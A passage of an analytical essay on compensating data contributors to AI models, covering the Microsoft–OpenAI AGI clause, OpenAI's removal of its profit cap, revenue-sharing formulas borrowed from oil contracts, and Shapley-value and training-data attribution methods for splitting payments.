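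The 36-page contract became public seven years later as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which follows the charter almost word for word. According to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025), some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable even in 2019. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted the clause anyway because the company was so far behind in AI.

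A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. According to an account reproduced in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it gave investors. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a yearly profit before 2029.

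By 2025 the two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was. Futurism described Nadella as doubtful that anyone could reach it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI believed his company could soon declare it. According to Fortune (2025), only OpenAI had the right to make that declaration, and Microsoft worried that OpenAI would make it too early.

The companies then changed the terms twice within six months. OpenAI (2025) announced the first change on 28 October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) the second on 27 April 2026:

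| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Payments no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but other companies may have them too |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

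In February 2026, between the two changes, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. In April they made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

### Why the trigger was hard to use

The definition doesn't specify which work to count. Suppose desk work earns 55 percent of all wages, and a system outperforms people at 80 percent of desk work but can't do anything physical. It outperforms people at 44 percent of all paid work, so by that count OpenAI has not reached AGI. A lawyer who argues that the definition covers only work a computer could do will put the figure at 80 percent and conclude that OpenAI has reached it. The contract also doesn't specify whether the system must outperform an average worker or the best one.

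Billions of dollars then depended on that argument, and OpenAI, which would save the money, made the decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 20 percent of revenue. If that share applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, it came to about $2.6 billion. A declaration of AGI would have ended such payments and cut Microsoft off from new models just as they became most valuable. When a right ends all at once, both sides have a reason to dispute the date.

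The $100 billion test had the advantage of setting a specific amount. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that falls well short of AGI, and the test reportedly depended on the *ability* to generate the profits, which is a forecast. The amount also came from limits on investors' returns. OpenAI removed those limits in October 2025, leaving no maximum profit to refer to unless the contract had fixed the sum separately.

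An expert panel is a better judge than an interested party, but Transformer pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, so it protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but could not fix the vague wording.

Elsewhere in their contract, the companies used a countable substitute for capability. Microsoft could not train models above a certain size, measured in computing operations (Fortune, 2025). Anyone with the training records can check such a limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. The October 2025 terms kept computing thresholds only for cases where Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI, and set them far above the size of the leading models at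 the time.

An accountant can apply the April 2026 terms with a calendar and a revenue figure. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes analysts who think both companies were also reducing their dependence on each other, which probably made concessions easier. A contributor can copy the percentage and the countable base, but should be careful with the cap and the end date. Microsoft also owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it still gains if the company becomes enormously valuable after 2030, while an essayist with only a capped royalty on the same terms would not.

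If a contributor insists on a capability trigger, the contract should name a published test, the score required for payment and an outside body to run the test. Relying on one named test exposes the contributor to the same risk as SARcode's sellers, whose drug passed other studies but missed its goal in the one named in the contract.

### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

The second promise was closer to a windfall clause. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor could earn up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower.

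In the same announcement, OpenAI described itself as bound to its mission, "legally and personally", but warned that it might change how it implemented the structure as the world changed.

OpenAI reportedly loosened its cap on investors' profits before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, collects the public evidence. In 2021 Altman described the cap as being in single digits. In 2023 the press reported that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge. If the cap were fixed at 8 times the investment, for example, a stake growing by 11 percent a year would reach it in 20 years. With the increase, the stake would have to grow by 33 percent a year to reach it in the same time. Very few investments have ever done that, so the yearly increase alone would have meant that a cap that might well have applied almost never would.

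In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop its profit cap and move to ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but made less sense with many strong competitors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replied that investors would not press for the removal of a cap they never expected to reach. That is a strong argument, but investors might also have disliked the cap's complexity, and a very successful company could reach a cap set at a single-digit multiple of the investment without dominating AGI.

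Obsolete reports that the backers of OpenAI's last two funding rounds could also demand $26.6 billion back if the company failed to restructure by certain deadlines. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati of The Information report that OpenAI maintained the move to ordinary shares would satisfy its commitment to them.

OpenAI removed the caps on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at $500 billion.

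The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It brings in additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI has described how the warrant works in general terms, so an example with invented quantities has to do. Suppose a share costs $1 today and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each:

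- If the price is $9 after 15 years, the warrant pays nothing.
- If the price is $15, the foundation can buy for $1,000 shares that are worth $1,500. Its gain of $500 equals about 33 free shares.
- If the price is $20, the gain is $1,000, or 50 free shares.

Only the price on the expiry date counts. If the price climbs to $20 in the tenth year but falls back to $9 by the fifteenth, the foundation gets nothing.

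Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) carries a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. The filing valued the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. A right that would pay nothing today can still be worth billions because it might pay a lot in 2040.

### Did the nonprofit lose or gain?

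Critics think the nonprofit gave away most of what it owned. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that under the caps the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's future cash. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss above $250 billion and thinks there is a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He had argued earlier that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares. At the October valuation, half would have been worth $250 billion, or $120 billion more than the nonprofit received, so his larger estimates depend on OpenAI becoming far more valuable.

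The company's case is mostly about timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board chair, emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. It could commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Under the caps, it would have received nothing until investors had taken their full returns. According to its filing, the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The nonprofit also got more than the tens of billions in compensation that Obsolete had predicted in May.

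Which side is right depends on how much OpenAI pays its owners over its whole life and on the total that investors could have taken under the caps. Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion for that total but considers it low, partly because OpenAI has raised more money since. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive at different levels of lifetime payments, using both that estimate and an assumed total of $600 billion.

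| Total paid to owners | Old rules, investors take up to $272 billion | Old rules, investors take up to $600 billion | New rules, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $400 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus anything from the warrant |

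The nonprofit does better under the new rules if the total stays below about $368 billion with Levine's figure, or about $811 billion with the higher one. Above those points it does better under the old rules, and far better at the highest totals. The cap was designed for those highest totals, so the critics are right on this measure. The warrant replaces some of the loss, but nobody outside can say how much.

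The company could reply that the caps would have kept investors away, and that a large share of a smaller company is worth less. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have sold new shares without a cap and kept the caps on old investments. That would have raised the new money without a gift to earlier investors. The new investors' right to their money back may have made this approach harder in practice.

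The nonprofit kept more control than critics had feared. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticizes the financial terms, thinks these provisions are about as good as anyone could hope for after the conversion.

### The obsolescing bargain

OpenAI's two promises changed as the balance of power changed, which is common in long contracts. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies. A mining company still choosing between countries can ask for low taxes. Once it has built the mine, it cannot move it, and the government demands more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and it is a form of hold-up. Ecuador did this in 2006, when oil prices had risen far above those its contracts assumed, by passing a law that claimed at least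 half of the extra revenue.

Once a model has learned from a contributor's data, the contributor is in the same position as Vernon's mining companies, because the developer already has what it made the promise to get. Investors are in a much better position because a developer keeps needing more money. OpenAI's recent backers could attach conditions to each additional billion dollars, while the public, which was supposed to receive the profits above the cap on investors' returns, had nothing more to offer.

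Microsoft's experience also fits the pattern. It accepted the AGI clause when it was behind. By 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion and could veto any major funding decision that diluted its stake, as Jin reported, and it obtained rights that continue after AGI is reached.

A contract lasts longer if its terms already change with success, because neither side has to demand a new deal. Oil contracts offer a tested way to do this.

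### A share that rises with the ratio of revenue to cost

Some oil-producing states, including Tunisia and Peru, have used contracts in which the state's share depends on the R-factor, the ratio of the company's total revenue to its total costs so far. When the ratio is below 1, the company has not yet recovered its costs, and the state takes little. The state's share rises as the ratio rises.

The same scale could work for a fund that pays data contributors. Suppose the developer pays the fund:

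1. 1 percent of the year's revenue while total revenue is no more than total costs
2. 3 percent once total revenue is above total costs, up to twice as much
3. 6 percent once total revenue is more than twice total costs

| Year | Costs | Revenue | Total revenue divided by total costs | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | $4 billion | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 1% | $40 million |
| 2 | $2 billion | $11 billion | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 | 3% | $330 million |
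| 3 | $2 billion | $15 billion | 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 | 6% | $900 million |

The fund receives $1.27 billion over three years, about 4.2 percent of revenue. A flat 4.2 percent rate would raise the same total but would cost the developer about $170 million in the first year, when it was $4 billion short. On OpenAI's 2025 figures alone, the ratio is 13.07 ÷ 34, or about 0.38, so the fund would receive 1 percent of revenue, about $131 million, even though the company had no profit to share.

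The weak point is the cost figure, because the developer can lower its rate by spending sooner. In the third year, it can bring $3 billion of spending on its next model forward by a few months. Total costs rise to $15 billion, the ratio falls to exactly 2, and the rate drops to 3 percent. The developer saves $450 million by changing the timing of spending it had already planned. Oil companies have the same incentive, so states audit their costs and reject some of them.

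The contract can reduce the reward by using brackets, as the windfall formula does. The third year's payment is then $630 million. The rate is 3 percent on the first $9 billion of revenue, which brings the total to $24 billion, or twice the costs, and 6 percent on the remaining $6 billion. With brackets, moving the $3 billion saves $180 million instead of $450 million. The contract should also list which costs count, and leave out the cost of any model trained without the contributors' data.

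A rising scale addresses Vernon's problem for only one side. A government or a contributors' fund has less reason to reopen the deal, because its share grows without renegotiation. But the developer owes its highest rate when it is richest and has the most to gain from escaping the agreement.

### Making the promise last

The parties to a windfall clause or revenue share can give contributors a right to sue by naming every contributor, or an association acting for them, as a third-party beneficiary. American law generally lets such an outsider enforce a contract if the signatories intended that person to benefit. The signatories can usually change the contract until the beneficiary has accepted it or relied on it, so the clause needs the same safeguard against later waivers as the specimen reopener.

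An outsider can also lose a claim by suing too late. Musk claimed that OpenAI and two of its founders had breached a charitable trust, but a jury rejected the claim in May 2026 because he had missed the deadline for suing (Swift, 2026). Annotators and essayists, who have far less money for legal advice, can miss a deadline too. To protect them, a contract can start the period for suing only when the company publishes the relevant accounts.

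Public officials can enforce a promise to charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring, and they used it to bargain. California obtained 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to any change in the company's control or mission. But the officials accepted a deal that removed the caps, and no law obliges their successors to get involved.

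Another approach is to give a trust shares in the company at the start. The company then has no large bill to avoid later, because the trust already owns part of it and gains whenever the other owners do. The trust needs protection against dilution. If the company sells new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, a 26 percent stake shrinks to 20.8 percent, although the money raised may make the company more valuable.

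The trustees also have to be independent of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) found that the OpenAI Foundation shared all but one of its board members with the business it controls. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares that only it can surrender, so those shared board members could give up that control. Mowshowitz asks what would happen if Altman wanted the foundation to do so. A trust for contributors would be safer if the contributors elected the trustees and company staff could not serve.

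Ownership doesn't guarantee that money reaches anyone either. The Chronicle notes that the OpenAI Foundation has no minimum yearly payout. Ordinary private foundations in America must distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would be roughly $8 billion. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, but it received the shares only at the end of October, and selling shares in a private company takes time, so 2026 will be a fairer test. A trust deed for contributors can set a minimum yearly payout.

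Small early payments, one of the six requirements in the windfall formula, mean the payee has the staff and records to notice at once if a payment stops. But a firm can pay $40 million a year without complaint and still refuse the first $900 million. Small payments may even help the firm, because they buy goodwill cheaply and make the low figure look normal. Early payments are better evidence that the firm will keep its promise when they rise with revenue every year, as they would on the scale above, because each increase tests its willingness to pay a little more.

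All of these devices need disclosure, because nobody can enforce terms they have never seen. OpenAI has a poor record of disclosure. A trial made its 2019 contract with Microsoft public, a leak revealed its 2025 accounts, and the press reported the change to its profit cap without confirmation from the company. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain have published five indicators for judging whether OpenAI uses its new structure to advance its charitable mission. Outsiders can use these to monitor conduct, but they can't check a formula without its numbers. When OpenAI announced the foundation's warrant, it did not publish how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders could not calculate what even a twentyfold rise in the share price would bring the foundation.

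## Dividing a payment among many contributors

A company that keeps its promise pays one sum, which someone then has to split among the contributors. The contributors' fund with the rising share would receive $40 million in its first year and $900 million in its third, perhaps on behalf of millions of people.

The fund can divide a payment by marginal value, which is the value that would be lost if one contribution were removed. It can also use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project. This method averages what a contribution adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Or the fund can count works, words or hours, regardless of what the model learned from them.

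### One example, three splits

Suppose a model gains an ability worth $120 million when its developer trains it on dataset A together with either B or C, which contain the same information.

Without A the ability disappears, so A's marginal value is the full $120 million. Removing only B or only C changes nothing, because the other does the same job. A split by marginal value therefore gives A the whole payment.

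For the Shapley value, the fund lists all six orders of arrival and credits the money to whichever dataset completes the ability:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $0 | $120 million | $0 |
| A, C, B | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| B, A, C | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| B, C, A | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| C, A, B | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
| C, B, A | $120 million | $0 | $0 |
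| Average | $80 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Dividing the payment by a count of datasets or words ignores all this. If each of the three owners has one dataset, counting datasets gives each owner $40 million. If A's dataset has 2 million words, B's 9 million and C's 1 million, counting words gives A $20 million, B $90 million and C $10 million, although C's dataset does the same job as B's with a ninth of the words.

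The marginal values here happen to add up to the money available. If C did not exist, removing either A or B would destroy the ability, and the two owners would have claims totaling $240 million on $120 million. If B and C could each produce the ability alone, neither would have any marginal value, and the fund would pay nobody. Shapley values always add up to the total. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists three other properties. Contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing, and when a fund combines two products, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares from the two. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

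Measurements of AlphaFold's accuracy show the difference. AlphaFold lost 6.1 points without BFD and MGnify, two of the databases it searched. BFD adds 5.4 points if it is added before MGnify and 0.4 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.9. MGnify's is 3.2, and the two values add up to the full 6.1 points.

### Why the date of arrival matters

A buyer could skip the averaging and pay for each dataset according to the value it adds on the day it arrives. If the order is B, A, C, the buyer pays nothing for B, because it adds nothing when it arrives. The buyer then pays $120 million for A, which completes the ability, and nothing for C, which adds nothing new. If A had come first and B second, the buyer would have paid the full $120 million for B, with the same data. The crystallographers of the 1970s were in the position of B's contributor, because no program could yet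 learn from their structures.

Payment on arrival also rewards waiting. The owners of A and B each earn nothing by contributing first and $120 million by contributing second. Both may wait, in which case the ability never appears.

The Shapley value removes the reward for waiting, but the payments change whenever someone new arrives. A and B alone would get $60 million each. If C joins and can replace B, the ability is worth no more than before, but B's share drops to $20 million and A's rises to $80 million. A's owner would therefore gain $20 million by persuading someone to submit a copy of B. With B and 98 datasets that can replace it, A gets $118.8 million and the other owners get about $12,000 each.

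A fund can limit this by closing the list of contributors for each model when its training ends. Income from a model trained on A and B then stays split equally between them, and C shares only in income from later models trained on it.

### Estimating contributions to a real model

Attribution means estimating how much of a model's ability or income is due to each contribution. The direct way is to retrain the model without one contribution and compare the two models. Zhang and colleagues did this for each of their 22 music catalogues, which took 22 extra models. An exact Shapley value needs a model for every combination of contributors, so 22 catalogues would need about 4.2 million models.

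*Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, applied Shapley's rule to training data, valuing the data by its effect on the accuracy of a model's predictions. Randomly sampling some of the orders in which data can be added reduces the computation, but it still requires training many models, so developers of large models need a faster method.

Influence functions are the main shortcut. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. The calculation has four steps:

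1. For the answer, compute a gradient, which is a list saying how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the model's error.
2. Compute the same kind of list for the training example.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A large positive total means that learning the example pushed the model towards the answer.
4. Correct for the way parameters interact. The full correction for a model with 4 billion parameters is a table with 16 billion billion entries, so methods such as TRAK, EK-FAC and LoGra use much smaller approximations.

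In-Run Data Shapley, a method from 2024, calculates contributions while the model trains. At each training step, it estimates how much each example in that step improved the model and divides the step's gain among the examples. At the end, it adds up each example's shares. The method needs only one training run, but the result applies only to that run.

To test such methods, researchers delete a random 1 percent of the training data, use the method to predict how the model's answers will change, and then retrain the model. After many deletions, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the largest recent advance on this test. Its method replays the whole training run backwards to compute the exact effect of a slight change in each example's weight. One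 replay takes about as much computation as training and gives scores for only one answer. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with a method called SPELL, which mixes many answers into each replay and then estimates the separate scores.

| Method | Model | Replays | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, tested by Ilyas and Engstrom | Small image classifier | One per answer | 0.96, against 0.25 for older methods |
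| MAGIC, tested by Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters | One per answer | 0.97, against guesswork for older methods |
| MAGIC, tested by Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million parameters | 500 for 500 answers | 0.995 |
| SPELL, tested by Chen and colleagues | The same language model | 100 for 500 answers | 0.55 |
| SPELL, tested by Chen and colleagues | The same language model | 50 for 500 answers | 0.39 |

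The scores are high, but they don't yet give a fund what it needs. If a training run costs $50 million, exact scores for 1,000 answers would cost about $50 billion. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on a small set of examples (2,048 in the smaller test). They left out the much longer first stage, which uses most of the books and web pages.

MAGIC also estimates something close to marginal value. It would score B and C at zero in the example above, because a small change to either makes no difference while the other is there. Random deletions seldom reveal this weakness, because when researchers remove 1 percent of the data, the chance of removing both of two duplicates is only about 1 in 10,000.

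Methods that need less computation have been applied to larger models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a small program to predict influence using one language model with 0.5 billion parameters, then applies it to related models with up to 7 billion. When its predictions were compared with 100 retrained models, the program beat LoGra on all four test collections for the smallest language model.

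Researchers can also test a method by planting falsehoods in a model's training data. *DATE-LM* (2025) used false statements such as one that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. For each method, the researchers removed the ten examples it ranked highest for a given subject, then retrained the model. Attribution methods found the responsible examples better than simpler techniques did, so models retrained without those examples repeated fewer falsehoods.

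Facts that appear in many documents are much harder to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact came from one document, TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents. When each came from 50 differently worded documents, it found less than 10 percent. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent.

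The researchers found two reasons why standard methods miss relevant documents. The methods average over a whole document, even though only a few words state the fact. They also give little weight to words that the model predicts well. If the model gives the right word a 99 percent chance, the method keeps only 1 percent of that word's signal. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is progress, but finding the right documents is easier than deciding how to divide money among them.

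### Royalties based on attribution

Wang and colleagues designed a royalty for each picture or text that a model generates. Their method goes like this:

1. Train a model on public-domain data alone, and others on that data plus each combination of owners' works.
2. Measure how much likelier each model is than the public-domain model to produce the output that the user received.
3. Take logarithms and compute each owner's Shapley value from them.
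4. Replace negative values with zero and divide the royalty in proportion to the rest.

Suppose a picture is 8 times as likely with painter X's works in the training data as with neither painter's, twice as likely with painter Y's, and 8 times as likely with both. The base-2 logarithms of these gains are 3, 1 and 3. X's works add 3 if they come first and 2 if they come second, an average of 2.5. Y's works add 1 if they come first and 0 if they come second, an average of 0.5. Dividing a 60-cent royalty in proportion to these averages gives X 50 cents and Y 10 cents.

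They tested the scheme on the works of four famous painters, the logos of four brands, and, using a language model with 410 million parameters, five text collections. The shares were mostly as expected. For a medical abstract, for example, the collection of medical abstracts scored highest and Wikipedia scored a little above zero.

The formula pays out the whole royalty even when none of the owners contributed much to the output. For logos of brands that none of the four owners held, it split the royalty almost evenly among them. Wang and colleagues consider that split reasonable, but a minimum score, below which the money goes to a common fund, would avoid paying owners who contributed very little.

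They also propose setting the developer's share by counting the developer as a contributor without whom the others' contributions are worth nothing. In the example with A, B and C, the developer and A would get $50 million each, and B and C $10 million each. When datasets add value independently, this rule gives the developer half. It ignores what the developer spent, so it is better as a starting point for bargaining than as the final split.

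Because the method needs so many models, Wang and colleagues recommend it for a handful of owners with large collections. They suggest computing shares for a sample of a day's outputs and applying the averages to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests favoured a fixed fee for nearly all creators, extended the idea by scoring whole catalogues instead of songs. The signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to close half the gap between today's methods and perfect attribution.

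Their two audio methods gave scores on very different scales. If the fund fixes the total first and uses scores only to divide it, an error that multiplies everyone's score by the same number doesn't change anyone's share, but errors that differ between creators still do. The fund also needs more than a ranking, since scores of 40, 35 and 25 put three people in the same order as scores of 97, 2 and 1 but give them very different shares. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents a quick method that learns only the ranking, and acknowledges that it may lose the size of each influence, which the fund needs to set payments.

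### Why one contribution is worth so little

Economists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect rainforests as a source of new medicines. *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) calculated an upper limit on what one more species is worth to a company looking for a drug.

In their model, the company tests species one at a time until it finds what it wants. An extra species matters only if all the others fail. Its value for one search is

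(pR − c) × (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that a species yields the drug, R is the reward for finding it, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the inputs: a chance of 12 in a million, a reward of $450 million, a cost of $3,600 and 250,000 species.

- A test brings in $5,400 on average and costs $3,600, so it gains $1,800.
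- The chance that all 250,000 other species fail is about 5 percent, so the extra species is worth about $90 for one search.
- With 10.52 searches a year for ever, and future money discounted at 10 percent a year, it is worth about $9,400.
- Protecting one more hectare in western Ecuador, the richest area they studied, saves about 0.002 of a species, so a hectare is worth about $21.

Better odds don't make the extra species more valuable. If p rises to 40 in a million, a test gains $14,400 on average, but the chance that every other species fails drops to about 1 in 22,000, so the extra species is worth 65 cents for one search. If p falls to 8 in a million, a test only covers its cost, so the extra species is worth nothing. Simpson explains in Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* (1997) that useful species are either so common that one more is redundant or so rare that one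 more is unlikely to help.

By the same formula, the whole collection is worth about $143 million for one search, or $570 per species on average. Payments equal to each species' marginal value of $90 would total only about $22 million. The Shapley value would assign each of these identical species the full $570. A single web page likewise adds little on its own, because a model that loses one account of a well-known fact has thousands of others.

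Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, replied that companies don't search for drugs at random but use ecology, taxonomy and traditional medicine to choose what to test. A frog, for instance, has no hard shell and defends itself with poisons, so its skin is a good place to look for active chemicals. Testing a promising species first saves a company the cost of testing many poor ones, even when species are plentiful. When Rausser and Small added this to the model, they valued the best land at about $9,000 a hectare. They agreed that species with no special promise are worth almost nothing.

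Costello and Ward compared the two calculations and found that the order of the search explained only about 4 percent of the gap. Under Rausser and Small's other assumptions, land in western Ecuador was worth $8,836 a hectare with a random search and $9,177 with the best possible order. Most of the gap came from the inputs, which neither paper had defended in detail. For example, cutting the number of competing species from 250,000 to about 40,000 made a species worth 12.5 times as much. Using inputs from published research, Costello and Ward estimated an average of $1.23 a hectare for the richest area, or $14 if some species were known to be better prospects than others.

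An author's score therefore depends on which texts count as substitutes. An essay on a rare disease is worth almost nothing if every text on the web counts, but perhaps a lot if only the six other essays on that disease do. Rausser and Small's reply supports paying more for such work, but not for the average page.

### Results that depend on the test and the run

A fund has to choose which outputs to measure contributions on, and that choice can decide who gets paid. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament debates in many languages, scored below zero for medical text, so it would have earned nothing. A test based on translation might well have put it first. A random sample of customers' real requests is probably the fairest choice, as long as the developer can't pick the sample.

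Scores for past use are also a poor guide to what a developer should buy next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that the examples with the most influence on a model need not be the best ones to train on later. A fund meant to encourage new work needs a separate budget for it.

Training on the same data can also produce different models, because each run starts from random numbers and processes the data in a random order. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that no method can trace this variation to the data, because the data did not cause it. They avoid the problem by fixing every random choice, which makes exact scores possible for one particular model. But an essay's score then depends partly on the random choices in that run. If its effect in five runs is 3, −2, 0, 4 and −1, a fund that looked only at the fourth run would pay five times the average of 0.8. Averaging over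 runs is fairer but multiplies the computation required.

### Gaming the split

Contributors can inflate their shares by copying or splitting their data, without adding anything. If B and C can each produce an ability worth $120 million alone, each gets $60 million under the Shapley value. If B's owner registers a second copy under another name, each of the three datasets gets $40 million, and B's owner collects $80 million. In the original example, A's owner gets $80 million, but would get $100 million in total by cutting A into two halves that are useless separately and registering each half. Wang and colleagues recognise that their scheme is open to copying, merging and splitting, and leave a remedy to future work.

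Removing duplicates before the calculation is an obvious precaution, but near-duplicates are harder to spot and can make estimates too low or too high. Removing one near-duplicate changes little, so its marginal value is close to zero. Methods that score each example separately and add up the scores can instead over-count near-duplicates, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) mentions as a reason to model how examples interact.

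The developer has more power to distort the split, even when an independent auditor does the scoring. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as works whose authors were owed money and 5 as free. The auditor divided each dollar equally among the 1,000 training passages with the highest scores, and the 15 books' authors received 72 cents.

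The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books and partly reversed its training on the free ones. These methods pick up a weaker signal from text the model has learned well than from text it has learned badly, so the scores moved towards the free books. The authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra. One author lost 89 percent under TRAK. Meanwhile, a language model acting as judge matched the output to the right book in 82 percent of cases, up from 67 percent.

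The developer did not need access to the auditor's method. Extra training on valuable data is also normal, so a bad motive would be hard to prove. But the strongest version of the attack lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word in the authors' books from 68 to 48 percent. A milder version cut the authors' share by 36 percent and left accuracy at 58 percent. These results come from one small model, and a commercial developer might not accept such losses in accuracy. The correction by Yu and colleagues might weaken the attack, since it restores the signal of well-learned words, but Keating and colleagues did not test this.

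A simple count of books would have given the authors 75 cents regardless of any further training, close to the 72 cents that attribution gave them before the attack.

### When a coarse split is better

Attribution is worth paying for when there are few owners, each has a large and distinct collection, and the developer can afford to retrain without particular collections. An exact Shapley split among five publishers requires 32 models, though fine-tuned models may be good enough. With a million authors, the attribution scores are mostly noise, and calculating them could cost more than the fund holds.

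For most funds I'd expect a mixture to be best, so the rules might look like this:

1. Divide the contributors into about five groups, such as news, books, code, science and forum posts.
2. Estimate each group's share by training on every combination of groups, and average the results over several runs. If that costs too much, let the groups negotiate their shares.
3. Fix the shares for three years, so that the developer gains nothing from adjusting a model before an audit.
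4. Remove duplicates, then divide each group's money by a count of works that were public before training began.
5. Limit what any one person can receive from the count.

Suppose the fund has $40 million and the book group's share is 30 percent, or $12 million. If the group has 300,000 authors with one book each, every author gets $40. Payment by the word would give a novelist with 100,000 words twenty times as much as a poet with 5,000. Without the limit per person, payment by title would let a novelist register 30 chapters as 30 books. The date in the fourth rule stops people from writing filler to claim more.

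A coarse split can drive away the people a developer most needs. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, equal terms make the creators with the best alternatives leave first, and these tend to be the ones with the most distinctive styles. Each departure also does more harm than the one before. These departures are a serious problem for new work, so the fund should let contributors opt out of the count and negotiate their own price for future data. They matter much less for work a model has already learned from, because contributors can no longer withdraw it.

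Even a rough split needs a list of contributors, and people will argue about who belongs on it. International biodiversity funds face a similar dispute when they divide money among countries. Paying every resident the same amount avoids the need for a list, but the payment is then no longer linked to contribution.

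## Data dividends and public shares in AI companies

A data dividend is a payment to the public, or to a public fund, for the use of data that people have collectively produced. The simplest form pays every resident equally. Some plans would raise the money with a fee or tax on AI companies. Others would make the public a part-owner of the companies and pay out its share of their profits.

### From data as labour to a dividend

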